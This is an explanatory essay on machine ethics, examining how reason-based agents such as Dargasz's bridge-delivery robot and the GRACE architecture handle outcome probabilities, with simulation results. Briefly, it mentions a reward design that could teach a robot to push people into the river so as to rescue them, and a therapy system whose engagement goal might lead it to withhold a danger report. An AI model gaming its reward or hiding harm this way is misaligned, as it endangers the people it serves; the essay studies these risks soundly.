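# Whether moral machines should exclude outcome probabilities from decisions under risk

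## Choices under risk and machines that act on reasons

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that behave acceptably toward people. Many of the choices these machines face have uncertain results, and designers disagree about how to treat the probabilities. Some build reason-based agents, which use explicit rules to derive their duties from facts about the present situation, such as "a person is in the water", and then act within those duties. In the strict form of this design, the probability that an action will save or kill someone does not affect the machine's duties. Other designers think these probabilities matter morally.

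### The bridge case

The running example in this literature is a delivery robot at a river. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a version in which the robot has to carry a package from the north shore to the south shore over a narrow bridge. People walking in the area sometimes fall into the river, and anyone who does soon drowns unless the robot pulls them out. People also cross the bridge, and the robot may push them into the water if it collides with them.

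In the hard case, one person is drowning and a second stands on the bridge, blocking the robot's way. The robot can wait for the bridge to clear and risk arriving too late, or hurry across and risk pushing the second person off.

In the earlier grid world of *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), a robot that enters an occupied square of the bridge always pushes the person standing there into the water. Dargasz's later simulation has a setting for the probability that a collision pushes someone off. Another setting makes drowning happen either after a fixed number of steps or at random, with some probability at each step. Dargasz supposes that human onlookers' intuitions about the right action can also shift with the likelihood of a push, the severity of the harm and the chance of still reaching the person in the water after waiting.

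An outcome is a possible result of an action. Four outcomes matter on the bridge: both people live, only the swimmer dies, only the person on the bridge dies, or both die. An outcome probability is the chance that an action leads to a given outcome. A decision is made under risk when these probabilities are known or estimated. When nobody can estimate them, decision theorists often call the situation one of uncertainty, though much of the literature uses "uncertainty" for both cases. The simulated bridge is a case of risk because the programmer sets the probabilities. A real robot in its first week on a real bridge may have no usable estimate of how often a collision sends someone over the edge, and without one it could not apply a rule that weighs probabilities.

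The usual way of weighing them is by expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, hurrying saves the swimmer nine times in ten and pushes the other person off the bridge two times in ten. The two events are independent, and anyone who goes off the bridge dies. Waiting saves the swimmer six times in ten and endangers nobody else. Each death counts as −1. If the agent hurries, only the swimmer dies with probability 0.08, only the person on the bridge dies with probability 0.18, and both die with probability 0.02, so the expected value is −0.08 − 0.18 − 0.04 = −0.30. The expected value of waiting is −0.40, so hurrying is better. If the chance of a push rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected value of hurrying falls to −0.60 and waiting is better.

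The formula does not require this scoring, which treats a death by pushing like any other death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that the number assigned to an outcome can represent the strength of the reasons to choose it instead of how good it is. Those reasons may depend on who does what to whom. Philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be put in this form, and Dargasz counts that against machines that learn morality from numerical scores.

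Reason-based agents start from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. For example, the fact that a person is in the water is a reason to rescue them, and the fact that a person is on the bridge is a reason not to barge across it. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a fact a reason, and some hold that no informative account exists. Dargasz finds this encouraging for engineers, because people evidently reason competently from reasons without having settled on one moral theory, and perhaps machines can too. A morally relevant fact is a proposition about the present situation that can serve as a normative reason.

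The robot has two rules for the bridge. Under the rescue rule, if a person is in the water, the robot must rescue them. Under the no-push rule, if a person is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off. Both are default rules, meaning that each yields a duty which a higher-priority rule can override. When the robot cannot obey both, Baum and colleagues call the situation a moral dilemma. They use the term in a deliberately weak sense, to mean that two moral requirements conflict, without committing themselves to the stronger idea that every available action would be wrong.

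If reasons are facts, anyone who wants a machine to act on reasons has to decide whether a chance can be a reason. An example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, shows the difficulty. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. It seems she ought to prescribe A, although A is the one drug she knows is not the best. A also has the highest expected value. If relief scores 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the expected value is 90 for A and 0 for each of the others. The decisive fact is which drug kills, but Jill cannot know it, so she has to rely on the even chance that prescribing B or C would kill her patient.

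### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most of the agents in this debate rest on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has these parts:

- A state describes the situation at one moment. For the robot it contains its own position and, for each person, where they are and how long they can stay afloat.
- An action is a single step. The robot can move in four directions, stand still or pull someone out of the water.
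- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The chance that a collision pushes someone off the bridge is one of these.
- The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Dargasz gives a simple example: +1 for delivering the package, +1 for having rescued everyone, −1 for pushing a person into the water.
- A policy is a strategy that assigns an action to each state.

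Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Expected value is therefore built into the method, even when the agent is given no probabilities. In Q-learning, a common variant, the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every attempt. If collisions push people off twice as often, the penalty for pushing lowers the estimate by twice as much, so the agent's behaviour depends on the chance of a push even if that chance appears nowhere in the program.

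Designers who want such an agent to behave morally usually modify these same parts. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik's (2024) review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, lists 22 papers that modify the reward function, eight that modify the policy function and a handful that change something else. The most common approach produces a reward-trained agent, which learns its moral behaviour by maximising expected numerical reward. Baum and colleagues keep reinforcement learning for the delivery task but take the duties out of the reward. They attach labels to each state, such as "a person is drowning", and a separate module derives the duties from the labels.

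### How earlier systems treated chance

Machine ethics seems to have paid little attention to chance before reinforcement learning became popular in the field. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 survey, the usual source for this claim, as finding that "the effect of uncertainty is rarely addressed".

The survey gives that reading only indirect support. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) examined 49 papers describing 48 machines and sorted them by type of ethical theory, by non-technical choices such as how each system was evaluated, and by technology. It doesn't count how many machines can cope with uncertain outcomes, because none of its categories covers this. It does report that probabilistic reasoning and case-based reasoning were the least popular kinds of technique.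 Its table of technologies lists five systems that use probabilistic reasoning, and only one relies on it alone. That system, proposed in 2005, is a household robot that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The figure is only a rough proxy. The same table lists under "learning" a system built on a relative of the Markov decision process, which uses probabilities throughout. It also lists under logic and optimisation a system whose designers deliberately included uncertainty. The later reading is probably right about the general tendency, but it is an inference from the techniques used in the surveyed systems.

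According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), most existing approaches either assume that each action has one certain result or maximise expected utility.

### Four places for a probability

A moral machine can exclude outcome probabilities from some of its workings and use them in others, so the question of whether it should exclude them has more than two answers.

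A machine that acts on reasons can do without probabilities altogether. Several planning systems that Kolker and colleagues list in their 2025 paper check plans against ethical principles but assume that every action has its intended effect. Another system allows for uncertainty about what other agents will do, but handles it by optimism, pessimism or avoiding blame, without assigning probabilities. In the bridge case, a machine that doesn't use probabilities and ranks the rescue rule above the no-push rule will hurry whether the chance of a push is 0.2 or 0.5.

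At the opposite extreme, a reward-trained agent weighs the probabilities directly. With the figures used above, it hurries at 0.2, waits at 0.5 and switches at 0.3. No one chooses this threshold, which follows from the scores and the other probabilities. Dargasz therefore objects that designers of such agents have no direct control over how the machine settles a conflict of duties. However, an agent can weigh probabilities directly without adding everything into one sum. The method that Kolker and colleagues developed in 2023 compares actions partly by which is more likely to violate a moral theory.

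Probabilities can also enter as premises of moral rules. The robot might have a rule that gives the no-push rule precedence whenever waiting leaves a better than even chance of saving the swimmer, and gives the rescue rule precedence otherwise. In the example, waiting leaves a chance of 0.6, so this robot waits whether the chance of a push is 0.2 or 0.5. Dargasz sketches a rule of this form as future work. A simpler rule forbids an action only when its probability of breaking a moral rule exceeds some limit. Kolker and colleagues mention this as the common suggestion for duty-based ethics, since banning every action with any chance of a violation would be too restrictive, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued. For all such rules, someone has to choose the threshold at which they start or stop applying.

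The remaining option is to keep probabilities out of the moral reasoning but use them when acting on its conclusions, as Dargasz's agent does. Its rules respond only to facts, and estimates of what will happen play no part in determining which duty takes priority. But the robot still has to turn "do not push anyone off" into movements, and when collisions have uncertain results, it cannot do that without some idea of the odds. According to Dargasz, the robot obeys the duty as long as it stays on a course where a violation is "sufficiently unlikely", and it must be able to estimate that probability. A shield, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, can then block the steps that are too dangerous.

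The same division appears in the most recent design of this family. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use one module to work out which types of action are permissible, a second to choose concrete steps, and a third to block steps that do not comply. They acknowledge that when results are uncertain, it is hard to say whether a concrete step fits a permitted type, and that this may raise philosophical problems about decision-making under uncertainty.

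Those problems also affect the moral reasoning. Suppose the robot ranks the no-push rule first, and its shield tolerates a chance of a push of up to 0.25. If the actual chance is 0.2, stepping onto the bridge counts as compatible with the no-push rule, so the robot has no conflict of duties and hurries. If the chance is 0.5, the same step counts as a violation, the duties conflict, and the robot waits. The probability therefore determines whether the robot faces a dilemma, even though none of its moral rules includes a probability. The tolerance works much like a threshold written into a rule, but because it is part of a component that looks like engineering, a programmer may set it without anyone noticing that the choice was a moral one.

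## How a reason-based agent gets from facts to an action

Baum and colleagues took the logic for their 2024 bridge robot design from the philosopher John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), which models reasoning with rules that allow exceptions. Dargasz built a working version of the design in 2025 and changed some details.

### From facts to duties

Horty calls his model a fixed-priority default theory. It has three parts:

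- W, a set of propositions that the reasoner takes to be true
- D, a set of default rules of the form X → Y, where the fact X is a reason for Y
- <, a priority order on the rules

The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may be unranked. It is also fixed, meaning that a rule that ranks above another does so in every situation. Horty also describes theories in which reasons can change the order, but the robot does not use them.

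The robot has learned the rules and their order, while W describes the current moment. W contains the labels of the current state, such as "a person is on the bridge". In Dargasz's version, it can also contain standing knowledge, for instance that a drowning person is a person in need. W also lists the duties that the robot cannot currently fulfil together.

To find these conflicts, the program matches each duty with the courses of action that would fulfil it and records the first step of each. Two duties conflict if no first step suits both. Suppose the robot stands directly north of someone on the bridge, and the swimmer is further south. A rescue must begin with a step south, which is the only action that waiting rules out, so the program adds to W that the robot cannot both rescue and wait.

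In Dargasz's version, the two duties conflict only at this point. A few squares further back, the robot can move closer to the swimmer by stepping south without touching anyone, so both duties permit the step.

The program then looks for a set of rules that the robot can accept as a whole. Horty calls any selection S from the rules a scenario, and classifies the rules relative to it:

- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
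- A rule is conflicted if W and the conclusions of the rules in S imply that its own conclusion is false.
- A rule is defeated if some triggered rule ranks above it and has a conclusion that, together with W, rules out its own.
- A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it, or in symbols S = Binding(S). Horty intends a proper scenario to represent the rules an ideal reasoner would accept. The conclusions of those rules are the robot's duties. The program finds the proper scenarios by testing every possible selection of rules. Two rules give four selections, and ten rules would give 1,024.

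### The bridge cases

The rule about the person on the bridge has two versions. Baum and colleagues have the robot wait in front of the bridge while anyone is on it, and Dargasz has it avoid pushing anyone off. The logic is the same for both, so the no-push rule can represent either.

If nobody is on the bridge or in the water, neither rule is triggered. The only proper scenario is the empty one, and the robot continues its delivery. If someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, only the no-push rule is binding. If someone is in the water and nobody is on the bridge, only the rescue rule is binding.

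Both facts can also hold without a conflict, for example when the swimmer is close to the robot's own bank. Both rules are then binding, and the robot pulls the swimmer out without going near the bridge. The ranking has no effect, because one rule can defeat another only if their conclusions are incompatible.

When the two duties conflict, the result depends on the ranking. The table shows which rules are binding for each selection the robot might accept.

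| Rules accepted | Binding if rescue ranks above no-push | Binding if the rules are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue | Rescue and no-push |
| Rescue only | Rescue (proper) | Rescue (proper) |
| No-push only | None | No-push (proper) |
| Both | None | None |

Given the ranking, the robot cannot accept the no-push rule alone. The rescue rule is still triggered, because someone is still drowning, and it defeats the no-push rule because it ranks higher. The robot cannot accept both rules either. Together, their conclusions contradict the information in W about the conflict, and since anything follows from a contradiction, both rules are conflicted. The robot can therefore accept only the rescue rule, so it must hurry.

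Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios, and the robot picks one at random. Its overall duty is then to rescue or to hold back, and either fulfils it. Dargasz explains the random choice with the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose. The robot's moral reasoning uses probability only to make this random choice, which does not depend on what is likely to happen to the two people.

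### Learning from the moral judge

The robot starts with no rules and no ranking. It learns both from the moral judge, the person, group or program that corrects it case by case. The judge looks at the state, its labels and the action the robot took. If the action was acceptable, the judge gives no feedback. Otherwise, the judge replies with a duty the robot should have followed and the fact that was the reason for that duty.

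Suppose a new robot carries its package past someone who is drowning. The judge replies "rescue" and gives "a person is drowning" as the reason, and the robot adds a rule that links the two. The robot also ranks the new rule above any rules it had just acted on in that scenario, but here there were none, so no ranking changes.

Later the robot has both rules but no ranking between them. It faces the dilemma, picks the no-push rule at random and waits. The judge again replies that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot already has the rescue rule, so it only ranks that rule above the no-push rule. Dargasz adds a final step to keep longer rankings coherent. If one rule ranks above a second and the second above a third, the program also records that the first ranks above the third.

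After this one correction, the robot puts rescue first in every later case where the same facts bring these two duties into conflict.

The judge cannot include a probability in the reply. A human judge might have objected to the robot's waiting because the swimmer was going under and the person on the bridge had a firm grip on the railing, but the robot learns only that rescue outranks not pushing. The same judge might later object to a rescue because the collision was almost certain to throw a child into the river. Under the published procedure, the robot would then record that not pushing outranks rescue, while keeping the opposite ranking. The two rules would defeat each other, so neither would be binding and the robot would have no duty to either person.

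Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. For first implementations, they propose using a program with fixed rules as the judge, because its verdicts would always be consistent. But the judge in this example is also consistent. The two verdicts differ because the odds differ, and they appear contradictory only if the odds are ignored, since both cases carry the same two labels.

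### From duties to steps

In the 2024 design, the shield keeps only actions that could begin to fulfil all the robot's duties. If the robot is next to someone on the bridge and has accepted the no-push rule, the shield removes the step south. The robot can still move in the other three directions, stand still or try to pull someone out of the water, and it picks the best of these for the delivery. If it has accepted the rescue rule instead, only the step south is left.

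Dargasz treats rescuing someone as a moral goal, which the robot should achieve as well as it can. When the rescue rule is binding, a neural network trained only for rescues takes control until everyone is out of the water. Not pushing people off is a moral constraint, which the robot should respect while it does other things. When only this duty applies, the delivery network stays in control and the shield blocks its dangerous choices.

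A short proof shows that these two arrangements are compatible. When both duties are binding, the step chosen by the rescue network always respects the constraint. Otherwise, the duties would have no step in common, so they would conflict and could not both belong to a proper scenario. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the list of safe steps is correct. In the working robot, another trained network produces this list and can make mistakes.

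### Why the odds cannot change the ranking

The robot reasons only with labels, rules, conflicts and a ranking. Each label is either true or false. Each rule connects a label to a duty, and the ranking of the rules is the same in every case. Two situations with the same labels and the same conflicts therefore have the same proper scenarios.

The design excludes outcome probabilities in the sense that a change in the odds cannot change the robot's duties if the labels and the conflicts stay the same, because nothing in the reasoning represents that change.

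Probabilities are excluded partly because neither Baum and colleagues nor Dargasz gives the robot labels that describe them. Horty's logic would accept a label such as "the chance of a push is greater than one half" as the premise of a rule, because it is a proposition that is true or false. Even with such a label, a reason could not gradually become stronger as the probability rises, because a rule's rank is the only measure of its strength in a fixed-priority theory.

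In an earlier design that Baum worked on, reasons do vary in strength. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that responds to patients' calls and has to decide when to recharge its battery. A call may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, and the robot knows only how probable each task is. Patients can't state the urgency themselves, since they might be tempted to exaggerate it. One of the robot's principles is that it must answer urgent calls, but it can't apply this principle directly because it doesn't know which calls are urgent.

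The 2019 paper's remedy is to have the robot consider every state of the world compatible with its knowledge. For each state, the robot constructs an argument from every moral principle that would apply. An argument's strength depends on how probable the state is and how important the principle is. Designers can choose whether several minor principles may together outweigh a major one. They can also choose a precautionary setting, in which even a tiny chance that a principle applies is decisive.

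Most of these probabilities are about what is already the case, such as what the patient wants, rather than what an action will lead to. The 2024 design uses neither kind in its moral reasoning. It treats the labels as correct and ranks the duties that follow from them.

### Probabilities inside the labels

One of the robot's two labels is a prediction, because "drowning" means that the person will probably die unless somebody helps. Baum and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they describe the morally relevant fact as a person in the water "at risk of drowning".

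Identifying who is in danger is easy in the standard simulation, because everyone who stays in the river drowns and the simulator supplies the correct labels. At a real river, a robot with a camera would have to distinguish a person in danger from one who is swimming, floating or playing. An image classifier typically produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the label counts as true. With a cut-off of 0.3, the robot would start many unnecessary rescues, and with a cut-off of 0.9, it would ignore some people who then die.

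If a designer tried to avoid the prediction by using the label "a person is in the water", which a camera can check more directly, the robot would have a duty to rescue every swimmer. If rescue also ranks above not pushing, the robot would risk knocking someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer who is in no danger. The rule is plausible only if being in the water is reliably dangerous, as it is in the simulation.

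Dargasz discusses a variant in which people who fall in cannot climb out but do not drown. The robot still has a duty to pull them out eventually, but the duty is no longer urgent. Dargasz suggests that the robot should probably deliver its package first if the detour is short. The observable fact is the same in both versions, but the forecast is different, and this changes what the robot ought to do.

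The label for the other person, "a person is on the bridge", is less troublesome because it describes where someone is now. A sensor can still get that person's current location wrong.

### Probabilities in carrying out a duty

The rescue network learns by trial and error to maximise expected reward, so probabilities influence how the robot carries out a rescue but not whether it attempts one. The network receives its reward only when nobody is left in the water. Dargasz chose this because a reward for each rescue might have taught the robot to push people in so it could rescue them.

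The training also included a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a reward worth 10 per cent less for every step of delay. In an invented example, one route certainly saves the swimmer, while another is three steps shorter but works only eight times in ten. If a success on the short route is worth 1, the three extra steps reduce the value of the safe route to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The risky route is worth 0.8, so a fully trained network would choose it, although it saves fewer people. The discount factor is a routine setting in reinforcement learning, and Dargasz used the same value for deliveries.

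The no-push duty depends on a probability more directly. Dargasz trained a further network, the bridge-guarding network, to identify steps that would push someone off. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that observes a situation, takes one action, receives one reward and does not plan ahead. Dargasz trained it as an adversary, to find the action most likely to push a person into the river, with a reward of 1 for a push and 0 otherwise. Its score for an action estimates the reward, so the score is also an estimate of the probability of a push. The shield blocks any action with a score above 0.8.

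The robot ranks the available actions by how well they serve the delivery, and the shield lets through the highest-ranked one within the limit. Since the network evaluates only the next step, the robot may walk right up to a person on the bridge as long as it does not collide with them.

The exact cut-off of 0.8 made little difference in the world where the network was trained. Every collision there pushed someone off, so the cut-off only had to separate steps that cause a collision from steps that do not. Most of the scores Dargasz lists for colliding steps are within 0.01 of 1, and the scores for other steps are close to 0. A few collisions score only slightly above 0.8, and some scores are above 1 or below 0, so the scores are not true probabilities.

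Dargasz later used the same networks in a version where only half of all collisions push someone off. The bridge-guarding network still gave collisions the score near 1 that it had learned, so the shield treated a risk of one half as a certainty.

Retraining the network in the new version would probably make the robot behave worse, even though the estimates would be more accurate. The network's score for a collision should settle near 0.5, the correct probability. That is well below the shield's limit of 0.8, so the shield would stop blocking collisions. With nobody in the water and the no-push rule in force, the robot could then walk into a person on the bridge to deliver a package, with an even chance of pushing them off. A limit of 0.8 is far too high for the risk of pushing someone into a deadly river.

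Dargasz calls this shield highly prototypical and recommends replacing it with established methods from safe reinforcement learning. One of these is a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely and how severe a violation would be. It would give better estimates, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The moral judge cannot correct the 0.8 cut-off, because its replies can only add rules or change their ranking. In Dargasz's experiments, the judge takes the no-push duty to mean that the robot must not step onto the bridge while someone else is on it, and must stop if it is already on the bridge. The bridge-guarding network learned only to avoid collisions, so the judge objects to a robot that has all the right rules but gets too close to the other person. If the robot has already recognised the duty, the program ignores the objection. Dargasz suggests that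 the networks should also learn from human feedback, so that the judge could influence what counts as fulfilling a duty.

### GRACE and foreseeable harm

Jahn and colleagues extended the approach to almost any kind of AI system, including chatbots, with GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), a three-module architecture published in January 2026. The moral module applies default rules to observed facts to find the permitted types of action, such as "report the risk of harm". The decision module contains the original AI system, and the guard checks the steps that system chooses.

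GRACE allows probabilities outside the moral module. The decision module may estimate how likely a step is to turn out to be of a permitted type, and Jahn and colleagues think it will probably need to when results are uncertain. The guard blocks a step that is not "sufficiently aligned" with any permitted type, and in some settings its check will be "probabilistic at best". Jahn and colleagues do not say how high the probability has to be.

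One example of a reason-based agent is an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules. The privacy rule requires it to protect sensitive information, and the higher-ranked wish rule requires it to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule applies because the patient's location is sensitive, but the wish rule doesn't because the message contains no request. The only type of action permitted is protecting the location, so the therapist cannot send help and does nothing.

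A moral advisor, who has the same role as the moral judge, objects that the system should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds the rule "if harm is foreseeable, report it" and ranks it above the privacy rule.

The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The reporting rule defeats the privacy rule. It also conflicts with the wish rule, but no one has ranked these two, so the moral module permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish.

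The bridge robot would choose at random at this point. GRACE leaves the choice to the decision module, which may consider how likely the patient is to carry out the plan, whether an intervention would work, and which option better serves the module's own goal. In the example, the module decides to call for help because this best fits the aim of providing good therapy. The guard then checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

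The estimate of the patient's danger thus does not affect the duties, but it may determine which one the system follows when the moral module cannot settle the choice. This is more sensible than choosing at random when someone's life is at stake, but it leaves the most serious question in the example to the component that pursues the system's ordinary goals. If one of those goals were to keep patients talking as long as possible, the system might tell no one about the danger, and the guard would have no grounds to stop it.

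The premise of the reporting rule also contains a probability. In the more detailed version of the example, Jahn and colleagues write that the system must report a harm if it is "sufficiently foreseeable". There is little doubt about the harm when a patient announces a plan, but a great deal when a patient writes that they do not know how much longer they can go on. Before the rule can apply, some part of the moral module has to determine whether the harm is likely enough, which requires a threshold, even if nobody states it as a number.

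Once the premise counts as true, the probability has no further effect. A harm that barely passes the threshold overrides the patient's privacy as completely as an almost certain one. A harm just below the threshold does not count against privacy at all.

### What the design excludes

The shield's limit can determine whether the robot recognises a conflict, as the example with a tolerance of 0.25 showed for a robot that ranks the no-push rule first. If the robot ranks rescue first instead, the limit makes no difference when someone is drowning.

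Suppose this robot can reach the swimmer in time only through a collision. The shield estimates the chance of a push correctly but still blocks any step where that chance is above 0.8. If the chance is 0.7, the step counts as safe, so there is no conflict and the robot goes ahead. If it is 0.9, there is a conflict, but the robot still goes ahead because the rescue rule takes priority.

The design excludes any comparison of the odds once two duties conflict. The robot cannot decide whether to hurry or wait by comparing the chance of a push with the chance that the swimmer will die if it waits, even when one is far higher than the other.

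## What the restriction does in the bridge experiments

Dargasz tested the reason-based agent in simulated bridge worlds. In most of them the result of every action was certain, but in three tests drowning and being pushed off the bridge depended on chance. The moral judge always taught the agent to rank the rescue rule above the no-push rule, and Dargasz did not try the opposite ranking. Dargasz assumes the judge doesn't know how long a swimmer can stay afloat or how often a collision pushes someone off, and considers "rescue first" a defensible order for a judge in that position.

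### Tests without chance

The first world is a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous square and always falls into the river there. Every collision on the bridge also pushes someone in. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, but the agent cannot see the drowning timer.

The rescue network and the delivery network each trained for 3,000 episodes, where an episode is one run of the simulation, lasting at most 100 steps. The bridge-guarding network trained on 30,000 random positions. After 100 more episodes with feedback from the judge, the agent had learned both rules and their ranking.

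In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered its package every time. Somebody was in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued someone in all of them. It also pushed 44 people off the bridge, one in each episode where its duties conflicted.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a reward-trained agent in the same world for 30,000 episodes and gave it the same kind of test.

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
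|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescue score | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reward-trained agent pushed nobody because it had learned to wait. The person on the bridge soon moves on, and the swimmer can easily hold out for one more step. The agent loses 1 point for a push, while a step of delay, at the discount factor of 0.9, loses it at most a tenth of the reward for a rescue. The agent was not told the drowning time, but it learned by trial and error that waiting reduced its reward only slightly.

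The reward-trained agent scored higher on rescues because it had also learned where the walker would fall in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent begins a rescue only once someone is in the water, and it had often finished its delivery before that happened, so its lower score does not mean that it let people drown. Dargasz regards both of the reward-trained agent's strategies as overfitting, because they relied on peculiarities of one simulation that would not hold elsewhere.

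The 44 pushes are harder to excuse. According to Dargasz, the reason-based agent rescued everyone, including the people it had pushed. But it had knocked them into a deadly river to save a step when no one's life depended on it. Strictly speaking, this world contains no risk, since each outcome is either certain or impossible, so the agent ignored a forecast that was certain to be right.

An agent that ranked the no-push rule first would probably have done better here by waiting a step and then rescuing the swimmer. But if the swimmer had needed immediate rescue, the same agent would have let them die. The agent's labels are the same in both cases, so no fixed ranking can suit both.

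### How the rival's reward was weighted

The reward-trained agent owes its design to Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. They divide the reward into three parts: R₀ for the agent's own task, a negative R_N for breaking norms and a positive R_E for praiseworthy acts. On the bridge these stand for delivering, pushing and rescuing. The agent then trains on a single number,

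R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where w is the ethical weight. To find it, an algorithm first collects the policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. Among these it picks the ones with the best moral results, and then it looks for a weight at which they beat all the others in every state. Dargasz uses the smallest weight that achieves this.

The weight was 0.53 for episodes that begin in one fixed position and 3.56 for all possible states. The increase comes from a state where the agent is about to reach its destination but has to turn back for someone in the water. The reward for delivering is only one step away, so the reward for turning back has to be large.

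Dargasz then trained the agent with a weight of 3.45 and does not explain the difference. If both figures are correct, 3.45 was slightly too low to guarantee moral behaviour in that hardest state, although the agent made no mistakes in the test.

The ethical weight puts morality above deliveries, but it does not settle how rescuing compares with not pushing, because it multiplies the reward for rescuing and the penalty for pushing by the same amount. The designer sets that balance by choosing the sizes of the reward and the penalty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantee that the agent will not sacrifice morality to its task, but they assume that at least one policy is both best at obeying the norms and best at praiseworthy acts. No such policy exists if the swimmer can be saved only by a push, so the guarantee does not cover this conflict between two duties.

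*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the approach that goes further in that direction by handling several moral values at once. In its example of an autonomous vehicle, the learned behaviour depends on the order of the values.

In Dargasz's variant without drowning, putting morality strictly above the task had the side effect that a reward-trained agent starting next to its destination walked around it. Delivering the package would probably have ended the episode before the agent could earn a reward for the rescue.

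### The same rules on a changed map

Dargasz also changed the maps after training to see how the two agents would cope.

In a world with two bridges, the reason-based agent made 536 rescues in the 537 episodes with someone in the water, and pushed 17 people in 17 conflicts. Dargasz then moved the dangerous square from the southern shore to one of the bridges. The agent still identified rescue as its duty, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot, and its score fell to 99 rescues in 396 episodes. The reward-trained agent's score fell further, from 877 rescues in 877 episodes to 61 in 791.

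The reason-based agent was easier to repair. It needed only a new rescue network, while the rival needed a new ethical weight (2.2 instead of 1.95) and complete retraining.

In another pair of worlds, a person stood permanently on one of the two bridges. Both agents learned to use the free bridge, and then Dargasz moved the person onto it. The reason-based agent pushed 438 people in 1,000 episodes and detected no conflicts. It had the no-push rule, and the label "a person is on the bridge" was true, but the bridge-guarding network had never been trained with a person in that place and did not recognise the danger. The reward-trained agent pushed 195 people and delivered only 477 packages.

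A new bridge-guarding network stopped the reason-based agent from pushing people. However, the agent's delivery network still steered it toward the bridge that was now blocked, so it delivered only 586 of 1,000 packages. After Dargasz retrained the delivery network too, the agent delivered all 1,000 without pushing anyone.

Leaving forecasts out of the ranking therefore stops the quirks of one map from affecting the ranking, but they still affect what the agent does. The 438 pushes are about ten times as many as the ranking caused in the first test, and all of them violated a rule the agent had accepted as binding.

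The last map was larger, with nine by nine squares, three bridges and four people. The reason-based agent made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes with someone in the water, and again pushed one person for each of its 40 conflicts. This time there was no rival agent to compare it with, because the algorithm for the ethical weight did not finish within Dargasz's two-hour limit.

### Tests with chance

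For the random tests, Dargasz reused the agent from the first world unchanged. A collision now pushed someone off the bridge with probability 0.5, and a person in the water drowned with a fixed probability at each step. Every episode began in the same dilemma, with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge.

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescue score in 1,000 episodes | People pushed |
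|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

(The thesis gives the chance of drowning in the second run as 0.1, but its next sentence shows that this is a misprint for 0.11.)

The agent detected a conflict between its duties in all 3,000 episodes and put the rescue first each time, as expected from the design. The small drop from 761 to 719 is about what a slightly more dangerous river and chance variation would produce.

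One collision per episode at even odds should produce about 500 pushes, but all three runs fall short of that by more than chance would normally explain. The thesis does not discuss the shortfall. It is similar in each run, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

Dargasz suggests that people may object to the ranking because most rescues failed at 0.3. But a score of 413 is not in itself a reason to think the agent should have waited, since the river had become deadlier and an agent that waited would also have lost more swimmers.

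### What the rescue score counts

The agent earns a rescue point when it pulls the last person out of the water. After a push, two people are in the river, and the agent tends to go first to the nearer one, usually the person it just pushed. If it saves both, it earns one point. If it saves only the pushed person, it earns a point if the swimmer drowned before that rescue but nothing if the swimmer drowns afterward, even though one person survives in both cases.

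Dargasz reads the 761 points as 761 episodes in which the agent arrived in time to prevent a drowning. The actual number of such episodes could be higher or lower, because nearly half of the episodes had a second person in the water. The agent can also earn more than one point in an episode. After retraining for the moved dangerous square, it scored 417 points in only 396 episodes with someone in the river.

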